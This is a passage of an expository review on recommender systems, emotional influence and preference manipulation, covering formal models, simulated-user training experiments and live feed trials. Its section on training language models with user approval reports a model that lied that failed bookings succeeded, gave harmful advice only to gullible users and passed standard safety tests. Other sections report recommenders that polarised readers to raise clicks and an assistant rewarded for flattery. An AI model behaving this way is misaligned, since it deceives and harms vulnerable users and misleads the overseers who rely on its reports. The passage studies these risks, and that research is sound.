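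Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it is more moreish than the most valuable content, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. Engagement is a good guide when nothing is very moreish and all the content has about the same value.

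They also suggest asking users how satisfied they were and comparing the answers with session length. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. Asking people how much longer they stayed than they wanted gives an estimate of p/(1 − p). Ahmed and colleagues' finding about overstaying and regret is consistent with this pattern.

Mood isn't part of the model, but it could enter through p. Suppose a nurse has a p of 0.2 when rested and 0.75 when tired, with everything else as at the starting point. Tiredness would lengthen her average session from 2.25 items to 5 and cut its value from 3.75 to 1, even if her tastes stayed the same. An app that used mood as an input and minutes as its reward would gain reward by sending her a notification when she is tired.

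The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, so it avoids the problem of whose scores count and is an example of the privileged objective. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) offers a similar standard, defining considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) separates what an item adds to a person's life from its immediate pull, and lets both vary from person to person. That matters for the nurse, because a baking programme may be mostly temptation for one viewer and a real rest for another.

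### Whether users can teach the system

Some users skip things they would enjoy so that the system will stop offering them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game between users and a system that maximises engagement. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. If the listener lets the singer's songs play, the long listening time leads the system to offer more of them.

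To steer the system, the listener has to turn down songs that have some value now in return for better recommendations later. When other users' behaviour makes the system favour the tempting item, turning it down is worthwhile only if

user's horizon > b/(b − a)

where b is the value of the item the user really wants and a is the value of the tempting one. If calm music is worth 6 and the singer 5, the listener has to look more than six recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth only 2, one and a half is enough. So people find it hardest to steer away from things that are nearly as good as what they want. A user with too short a horizon plays along, and the system in effect aligns the user with its own objective.

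A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. If the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm music, and the effort of pressing the button is 0.5, the button reduces the horizon the listener needs from six to four. The button beside each title in Netflix's AI Discover might help in this way, but it applies to titles, and Shirali's listener would need one that applies to moods or occasions.

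Shirali also mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by affirming the client's feelings while delaying progress. Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them, as the listener knows which music suits work. But a client who feels better after every conversation may not realise that they are making no progress in therapy.

### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. Other researchers have proposed training systems to ignore the rewards they gain by changing users' preferences, or penalising changes that seem unnatural. Ashton and Franklin reply that some users are glad of a change even though the recommender may have caused it. To tell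 which users are glad, developers need to know their meta-preferences, or what they want their preferences to be.

They distinguish several kinds of preferences about preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, which is a preference about future tastes. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may welcome a new interest that comes from practice but resent the same interest if someone else schemed to create it. A person can have one of these preferences without another, and may, for example, feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it.

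Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict that a series of clips would change a user's tastes, it could ask for consent before showing them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct any mistakes.

An obvious reply is that a system could change the meta-preferences too. A user who at first wants to keep her taste for long programmes may no longer care after a month of watching clips. Ashton and Franklin accept this possibility and leave open how easily it could happen. They add that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. If so, changing them would at least take longer, but a system with a long horizon might still do it.

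Meta-preferences are also difficult to include in the objective. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent one directly, because its reward functions score events in the world and not changes from one reward function to another. A fixed penalty for causing a shift would be too small over a long enough horizon. In the worked example, the clips lead by 3T − 4 points over T evenings, so the penalty has to exceed 26 points to prevent the shift over ten evenings and 296 to prevent it over a hundred. If the user's objection to being changed is supposed to hold however high a plan scores, the system needs a rule that excludes any plan that causes the shift.

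Kanwal and Tran take this approach. They propose five constraints that a policy must meet before the system compares scores:

- Short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should not move preferences too far from where they would have been.
- It should not worsen factual errors that shape preferences.
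- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The second constraint doesn't separate the two plans in the clips example, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, and both plans leave a user who approves of the plan she got. The third would rule out the clips if the limit were strict enough, but it would also rule out the opera. Kanwal and Tran describe one part of that constraint as a limit on how quickly preferences change, but their formula caps the distance from the comparison case at every moment, so even a slow and welcome change would eventually exceed the cap.

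How much a system influences the user therefore depends heavily on the comparison case. The opera is a large influence compared with leaving the user alone, but it may be none at all compared with a good music teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may be the right comparison in some settings and a human tutor in others, and they acknowledge that the choice involves a value judgement.

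Finally, developers have to find out people's meta-preferences. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders frustrate desires about desires because they rely on behaviour, which reveals little about such desires. The nurse's clicks look the same whether or not she wishes she were reading a novel. Asking her would help, but the question may partly create the preference she reports. Brown describes an unhappy lawyer who doesn't realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer.

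Brown sees influence on meta-preferences as a normal part of how people come to know themselves. Friends and relatives often notice what suits someone before that person does, and their recommendations are most useful when they can explain their reasons. A recommender system might help in the same way if it gave its reasons and let users change its settings. So it isn't always wrong for a system to influence meta-preferences, which makes it harder to write a rule against such influence.

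### When emotional influence becomes manipulation

Some philosophers think that access to emotion makes a system especially dangerous. Farina (2026), in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suitably designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions and behaviour.
2. Emotion influences how people weigh up their motives, values and goals when they decide what to do.
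3. So AI systems can interfere with that process.
4. That process is what justifies calling people autonomous.
5. So AI systems can restrict people's autonomy.

Farina supports the second step with two accounts of emotion. On the stronger account, a moral judgement is an emotion that people justify afterwards by reasoning, so whoever controls the emotion controls the judgement. On the weaker account, emotions help people notice what they value, so a system that made someone angry would make them notice some of their values more and others less.

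The argument depends mostly on its first step, which already includes the idea of manipulation. Farina, drawing on the philosopher Michael Klenk, says that manipulation occurs when an injustice causes someone to have thoughts or feelings they wouldn't otherwise have had. The injustice is usually hiding the real reasons from them, as Iago does with Othello. It need not be deliberate, because reasons can also be hidden through carelessness.

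Suppose the nurse comes home low and a friend puts on a comedy to cheer her up. The friend has read her emotions and deliberately changed them, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Farina can agree, and uses a similar example in which a friend texts an invitation to a morning run to someone who has said they want to run more. The argument is only that access to emotion makes manipulation possible, not that all emotional influence is manipulative.

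The details of the case can change the verdict. If the friend doesn't say why they chose the comedy, the reason is hidden, but there is no obvious injustice, since the friend would explain if she asked and she would probably be touched. If the friend is cheering her up to ask for a loan, the same comedy looks manipulative. If the friend puts on a comedy every time she starts to talk about leaving her job, they may mean well, but she never gets to think the decision through, and on Farina's account such carelessness could be enough to count as manipulation.

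Farina sees a problem with an AI system when its users wouldn't consent to emotion recognition, don't know about it, or know about it but not its purpose. An app might tell the nurse that it adapts to her mood but not that it does so to lengthen her sessions. Farina counts an undeclared commercial motive as one possible source of injustice. That standard seems too broad on its own. A bookshop that puts cheerful novels by the till doesn't announce that it hopes to profit from tired shoppers, but everyone knows that shops want to sell things. A hidden motive matters more when the person would object if they knew about it, as the nurse might if she found that the app contacts her when she is least able to stop watching.

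Telling people how a system works may not prevent manipulation either. Ashton and Franklin agree with philosophers who think people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. For example, the nurse could read a full account of the app's methods and still stay up until one the next night.

Farina's argument is about what systems could do, so the present limits of emotion recognition don't refute it, but they do affect how much autonomy is at risk now. Kelly and Sharot found only very small links between people's mood and what they read, and a system that can barely detect or predict an emotion can't do much with it. But a system can exploit emotions without recognising them. If upsetting posts lengthen sessions, a recommender trained to increase time spent can learn to show them. An accurate estimate of how users feel would also let it choose whom to show them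 to and when.

Timing matters because a better mood can be what a person wanted or a means of influencing their next decision. Shi and Marini suggest using it for the second purpose, by having shops relax customers before making an offer. Farina accepts that emotional influence can be beneficial, for example when someone can't control how strongly they feel and would want help. The nurse who sets an app to help her wind down by eleven has asked for that kind of help, but she hasn't agreed to let the app time a subscription offer for when she is calm and half asleep.

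## Training experiments with simulated users

A formal model can show when a system would gain by changing someone's preferences, but not whether an ordinary learning program would learn to do this by trial and error. To test that, researchers train systems on simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people. Training takes thousands of interactions, and it would be hard to justify trying to change real people's tastes that many times. Researchers can also read a simulated user's preferences directly, whereas a real person's viewing log records only choices.

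The main weakness of this method is that simulated users change only in the ways their designers programmed. The experiments can therefore show which behavior an objective rewards and whether training produces it, but not how often systems change real people.

### Recommenders that change their audience

The best-known recommender experiments date from 2020 to 2022. A recommender that must predict clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked what makes a program start changing its users.

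A program trained to maximise only its immediate score should gain nothing by changing users' preferences. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which cooperating loses the program half a point in the current round but adds one point in the next. A program trained only on the current round's score should therefore never cooperate. Simple programs almost never did, but many cooperated under population-based training, which trains several copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. A copy that happens to cooperate scores higher in the next round, so it is more likely to survive. Selection therefore favoured long-term gains even though each program was trained only on its immediate score. A company might get the same result by running several versions of a recommender and keeping the one with the best monthly figures.

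Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Readers' interest in a topic always rose after the service put an article on it at the top of the page. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but also faster and larger changes in readers' interests. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each program to a different group of readers at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This failed, although a similar remedy had worked in the game.

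The researchers built the drift in interests into the simulated readers, so the drift itself isn't a finding. They found that the training method affects how far it goes. The narrowing audience also matters for studies of real logs. If a video app's viewers watch more soothing clips each month, their tastes may have changed, or the people who like thrillers may have left.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) rewarded a program for the clicks it got over 30 recommendations. It chose each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated reader, the "strong left" user, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance.

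With left-wing readers, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It couldn't polarise the centrist reader, so it showed articles that matched that reader's existing tastes.

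The strategy works because it loses few clicks at first. Showing the strong-left reader a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If 15 left-wing articles follow, the program gains more clicks than it lost as long as the chance of a click on each rises by more than two percentage points.

A much cruder recommender earned a similar reward. It picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy although a milder one would have done about as well. But the similar rewards also mean the trained recommender gained little extra reward by polarising people. The crude recommender wasn't neutral either, since about a third of its random picks would have come from the side a partisan reader opposed.

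Kasirzadeh and Evans also define when a system exploits its influence. Suppose the same training had taken place in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. If the resulting system would recommend something different in at least one situation, the actual system is exploiting its influence. Researchers can create that world in a simulation by deleting one rule, but they can't do this with real people.

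### Learning from logs how preferences change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning from data how preferences change, instead of writing the rules by hand. A company could then estimate how a new recommender would affect users' preferences before releasing it.

The method starts with logs of the menus that past recommenders offered and the items that users chose. It also needs an assumption about how choices depend on preferences. In the experiments, this was:

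chance of choosing a kind of item ∝ its share of the menu × exp(β × its value to the user)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how consistently people choose what they value most. Suppose β is 1, and gentle programmes are worth 1 to the nurse and thrillers 0. She would choose a gentle programme 73% of the time from a menu split evenly between the two, and 92% of the time from a menu that was 80% gentle. In the model, the difference comes from the menu, and the inferred preferences are the same in both cases.

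Next, a neural network takes a user's history and estimates how likely each possible set of current preferences is. Nobody can check those estimates directly, but with the assumption about choices, they predict the user's choice from the next menu, and the log records that choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. In the process, the network learns how menus and choices tend to affect later preferences.

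To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers start with a user's history and let the recommender produce a menu. They use the network to simulate the user's choice, add the menu and the choice to the history, and repeat. They average many such runs to estimate how the recommender would change its users as a group.

The forecast alone doesn't settle whether a change is bad, so Carroll and colleagues compare it with two baselines that they consider fairly safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then train the new recommender to choose items that score well by all three sets of preferences:

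score = value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by random-menu preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally, so both weights were in effect 1.

For example, the user whose tastes shifted after one clip first scored programmes at 6 and clips at 5, then at 2 and 9. Suppose her preferences would have stayed the same with random menus. Each evening's total is her current score plus the two baseline scores, so a programme gets 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. The first clip gets 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, and each later clip gets 9 + 5 + 5 = 19. Over several evenings, clips have the higher combined total from the fifth evening, or from the second without the baselines. If both baselines had a weight of 1.5 or more instead of 1, clips would never have the higher combined total. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one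 grows every evening, so it can outweigh the gain from changing her tastes over any number of evenings.

But the example also shows a problem with the random baseline. If one clip is enough to change her preferences, random menus would soon change them too. She would then value a clip at 9 and a programme at 2, so the term meant to discourage the shift would reward it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they had to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. These users tended to adopt tastes that they expected the menus to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more consistently. Those users were easier to engage, so the recommender had an incentive to push others towards the same tastes. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured according to each set of preferences.

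| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-menu preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement by leading users to items that had no value under their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the long-horizon recommender from shifting users, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is a 30% drop, which a company would certainly notice.

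For those results, the researchers used the true rules by which the simulated users changed. They then repeated the training with rules learned from 7,500 logged histories of ten steps each. The penalty still worked, and the learned model ranked the recommenders in the right order. But it overestimated the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, which most needed monitoring. Judged by the random-menu preferences, that recommender's estimated value was 2.05, while its true value was −1.09.

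Like methods that learn from ratings, this one can't distinguish moods from preferences, so it could record the nurse's two bad months as a change in her preferences and her recovery as a change back. Adding mood estimates to her history might help if they were accurate enough.

The 2024 comparison of eight objectives found problems with both baselines, and later work has also questioned the assumptions about how users behave. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. The learned model could capture such resistance only if it appeared in the logs.

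### Training an assistant to improve a simulated mood

None of these recommenders targeted mood, but RLVER, a training method from the Chinese company Tencent, targets it directly. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to talk to simulated users about their problems. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user, with a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the user's inner thoughts, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answered in character.

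The conversation ended when the user reached the goal, when the score fell to zero or after ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation was:

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score at the end. A conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8, whether the user leaves with a workable plan or only with compliments.

Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing. The best version of the model, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, averaged 79.2 on the test scenarios after training, up from 13.3 before and close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of its conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its results on mathematics and programming tests barely changed.

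During training, the model gave more praise and more often showed a deep understanding of the user's feelings, but it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be partly right, since the untrained model's advice tended to lower the emotion score, and people in distress often want someone to listen before they want a plan. But the model may also have learned which replies raise the score when DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, as it did in both training and testing. When Wang and colleagues tested the same trained model on more reserved, harder-to-please users, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6.

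The researchers call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through set reasoning steps, but no real person's feelings are part of the calculation. They report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, which is some evidence that it recognises a good conversation. But training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps a real person, so the correlation may weaken. The researchers checked that the model wasn't simply writing longer replies, but they didn't check whether its praise was deserved.

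The score also depends on what the simulated user wants. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the assistant to agree. In others, the user wants help reflecting on their own behaviour. The method therefore rewards giving people the response they came for, which is flattery only in some scenarios. If the nurse has quarrelled with a colleague and wants to hear that it was all the colleague's fault, an assistant that agrees will probably score well. The score doesn't measure whether she is glad of that a week later, makes up with the colleague, or starts turning to the assistant instead of her friends.

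A concrete task makes it easier to test whether improving a user's mood comes at the expense of what the user needs. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained assistants to find information and make bookings for simulated users. When they rewarded only positive emotion, the users' average sentiment rose from 0.342 to 0.404 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. The assistants also left out or invented details more often. Rewarding both emotion and task success raised completion to 58.0%, with sentiment at 0.352.

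The trade-off did not appear with a different language model, where rewarding emotion alone raised completion from 47.5% to 49.8%. Feng and colleagues also tried the version trained with both rewards on real people, who rated their feelings after the conversation at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotional training. With about a hundred ratings for each, that difference could be due to chance. They did not test the version rewarded only for emotion on real people, so it is unclear whether real people would have been as pleased as the simulated users with an assistant that failed them more often.

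### Winning approval from susceptible users

A developer can also train an assistant on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up. Meta has tested this kind of reward with heart reactions from real users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the risks with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held short conversations, other language models supplied the users' approval or disapproval, and training made approved replies more likely. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics.

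When all the simulated users approved of replies that harmed or misled them, the model learned within a few rounds to give such replies. It encouraged users' harmful habits and agreed with extreme political views. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then changed the conversations about personal problems so that most of the simulated users approved of sound advice. Only 2% remained susceptible, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the assistant. The model learned to recognise these users and gave harmful replies almost only to them, even when the descriptions contained different clues and didn't mention gullibility.

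A hypothetical example shows why training favours harmful replies to susceptible users, and why a developer might miss it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of 30% of careful replies and 90% of harmful ones. Other users approve of 80% of careful replies. An assistant that is careful with everyone averages 79.0% approval, while one that gives harmful replies only to susceptible users averages 80.2%. A developer looking at average approval would see a slight improvement even though every susceptible user gets worse advice.

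None of the remedies that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable:

- They mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, but it made the model look better on standard safety tests.
- They used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them, which is harder to detect.
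- They ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores were no worse than before training.

The researchers also asked the model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. This weakens the case for trusting a system because it explains its recommendations, since training may also have shaped the explanations.

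The researchers chose the 2% figure, and it is not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. They also wrote the instructions that made those users approve of harmful replies. Williams and colleagues answer that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real people to respond this way, which is plausible. It also requires that the assistant can identify those people. The simulated users' descriptions made this fairly easy, while a real person may reveal less in a short conversation, or much more over months of use.

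These experiments trained the model over only one or two turns, so it didn't need long-term plans to learn manipulation. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't make the behaviour clearly worse. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. They didn't include real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead the people checking their answers.

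### How closely simulated users resemble people

In a later experiment, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both real people and simulated versions of them. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's earlier ratings and another to adapt to each person's own. A third received a written description of the person, and the fourth was a standard model. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's profile.

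The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people repeat their own. They also raised different topics from real participants, were too similar to one another, and were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen. Newer models may simulate participants better than GPT-4o.

These results suggest that simulated users may help a developer predict which of two assistants people will like better on average. Simulated users are a weaker guide to which people an assistant will affect and how, and the finding about the 2% depends on those differences between people.

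Participants preferred the two models trained on ratings to the other two, and adapting to the individual added little. Training on ratings also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The ratings came from real people, so these findings don't depend on assumptions about how users behave. The effects are much milder than those Williams and colleagues found, and Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether the models changed anyone's preferences. Participants judged each set of conversations immediately afterwards, in a session that took 52 minutes on average, so their ratings can't show whether they would still want a flattering assistant after using one for months.

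## Randomised trials on live feeds

Researchers can test how a feed affects people by randomly assigning users to different versions of it. The groups start out alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the feed. In a viewing log, such a difference might come from the users' own moods and tastes. However, a trial can show that a feed changed behaviour without showing why.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

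For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English, according to Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious*. It withheld some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of friends' negative posts from another. Each group had its own control group, which lost posts at the same rate regardless of their emotional content, according to section *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion* of the textbook *Bit by Bit*. Without those controls, researchers could not have ruled out that people wrote differently because they had less to read.

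*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested for emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones. When people saw fewer negative posts, the opposite happened.

The effect was tiny. *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment* quotes the researchers' defence of an effect size of 0.001 standard deviations. If two groups differ by that much, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 50.03% of the time. The researchers argued correctly that such effects add up across Facebook's huge audience, but they make little difference to any one person. The words people post are also an indirect measure of their feelings. For example, someone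 whose friends all seem gloomy may tactfully keep quiet about a promotion.

Critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. Cornell University had decided that it didn't need to review the study because its researchers who took part had access only to the results, according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*. The journal later published an expression of concern, reprinted by Retraction Watch, about informed consent and the chance to opt out. In a statement quoted in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014), Kramer replied that the researchers cared about Facebook's emotional impact on its users, and mentioned a worry that friends' negativity might keep people away from the site.

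People can reasonably object that a company tried to change their mood without their consent, even if the effect was small.

Later researchers asked volunteers directly how they felt. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) edited the images in a mock feed to change viewers' emotions so that they would stop browsing sooner. Participants rated their valence and arousal, and the edits shifted both their emotions and when they left. But each person browsed for only five minutes, and the feed wasn't their own.

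### Tweets that make people angry and tweets they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied people's real feeds without changing them. For 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Because the study audited the ranking at one moment, it can show what the ranking selects but not how months of exposure to it affect someone.

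The engagement-based tweets made people feel angrier, happier, more anxious and sadder. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for both happiness and anxiety and 0.09 for sadness. For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, reasoning that a company should want its users to come back.

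For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They wanted the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), but wanted the political tweets it chose less (−0.18). In Twitter's own experiments, the engagement-based ranking had made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

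Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on those answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It removed hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards opponents about as common.

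That may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds themselves and kept a similar level of exposure to opposing views. Their feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. If engagement were merely a noisy measure of what they wanted, their feeds should have had more in common with it than random ones. But people who arrange a feed for researchers may choose what they think they ought to read.

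### What people want to read and what they would like to want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested that second kind of wish in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained separate models to predict the two answers. They define an ideal preference as one a person would like to have, which is close to a meta-preference.

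In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. They were then recommended one of the remaining ten, selected by the "actual" model, the "ideal" model or a random draw, depending on their group. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one, but everyone read the recommended article whatever they chose. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Scores in every row except the first are on a seven-point scale.

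| Outcome | Article picked by actual preference | Article picked by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Enjoyment was positively correlated with clicks here, and both were negatively correlated with people's sense of being better off. A developer who optimised for how pleasant people found an article, instead of for clicks, would have recommended much the same things. So targeting mood doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to people's reflective preferences.

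The ideal-preference group was also willing to pay about 19% more for the service, though the service was hypothetical. The "ideal" model tended to choose personal finance tips where the "actual" model chose a paternity scandal, and people may rate finance tips as time well spent because that seems the respectable answer. Participants also read only one article, and someone who gets finance tips every evening may stop opening the app.

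### Feeds that ask people what they want

An analysis by the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that platforms seldom ask users directly and usually rely on engagement instead. Researchers have begun to test alternatives.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed some participants about what they wanted and generated feeds from their answers. These participants preferred the new feed to a baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Participants who filled in structured settings instead were almost evenly split, at 33% and 28%. The method a system uses to ask people what they want may therefore matter as much as asking at all.

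In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) followed people for longer, on YouTube Shorts. Compass is a browser extension that lets users list what they want to see more of or avoid. While they scroll, it asks whether particular videos fit the list and suggests additions. If the feed drifts from the list, the extension plays and likes suitable videos in a background tab, so that YouTube's recommender learns from simulated behaviour as well as the user's own. It also inserts and removes videos directly.

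Fifteen people took part over ten days. Barua and colleagues gave eight of them Compass and seven a version without the prompts or automatic corrections, assigning people alternately rather than at random. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% with the other version. Compass users revised their lists an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 in the other group. They felt more in control of the feed, but their ratings of whether their time was well spent weren't reliably higher.

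These lists show what users want on reflection better than clicks do, but users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, where Compass was suggesting them. They may already have had these preferences, or may have gone along with new ones. Users also mostly named topics and seldom mentioned how fast the feed moved or how compulsively they used it.

### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. A browser extension changed the order or content of the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 American volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants didn't know which version they had. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five new rankings, each meant to reduce hostility between political camps or spread reliable news. One ranking promoted compassionate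 and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 sources with different politics.

The new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on the researchers' broader index of polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The researchers found no effect on well-being.

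People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations). The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044, but also worsened reported experiences the most, by 0.068. A company might have kept or dropped this ranking depending on whether it judged it by social harmony or user experience.

Attitudes to political parties differ from tastes in media, but both are fairly stable evaluations, and here the attitudes changed because of what a feed showed. The volunteers had agreed to take part in research, but not specifically to become less hostile to the other side. Stray and colleagues chose that goal for them, as a designer does under the privileged objective. The trial doesn't establish whether the volunteers welcomed the change, though many people would.

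The effect also depends on which rankings a trial compares. Stray and colleagues note that earlier trials replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones and found no effect on polarisation. A ten-day trial on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which demoted hostile political posts, narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. Removing an engagement-based ranking may have less effect than deliberately changing what people see.

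### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A short-video company in China produced a lasting change in viewing without meaning to. In spring 2022 its app, which has over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to get people to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most of them under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The company randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. For them, between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a bonus to the ranking score of every reminder:

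score = the app's usual score for this user, video and time + b

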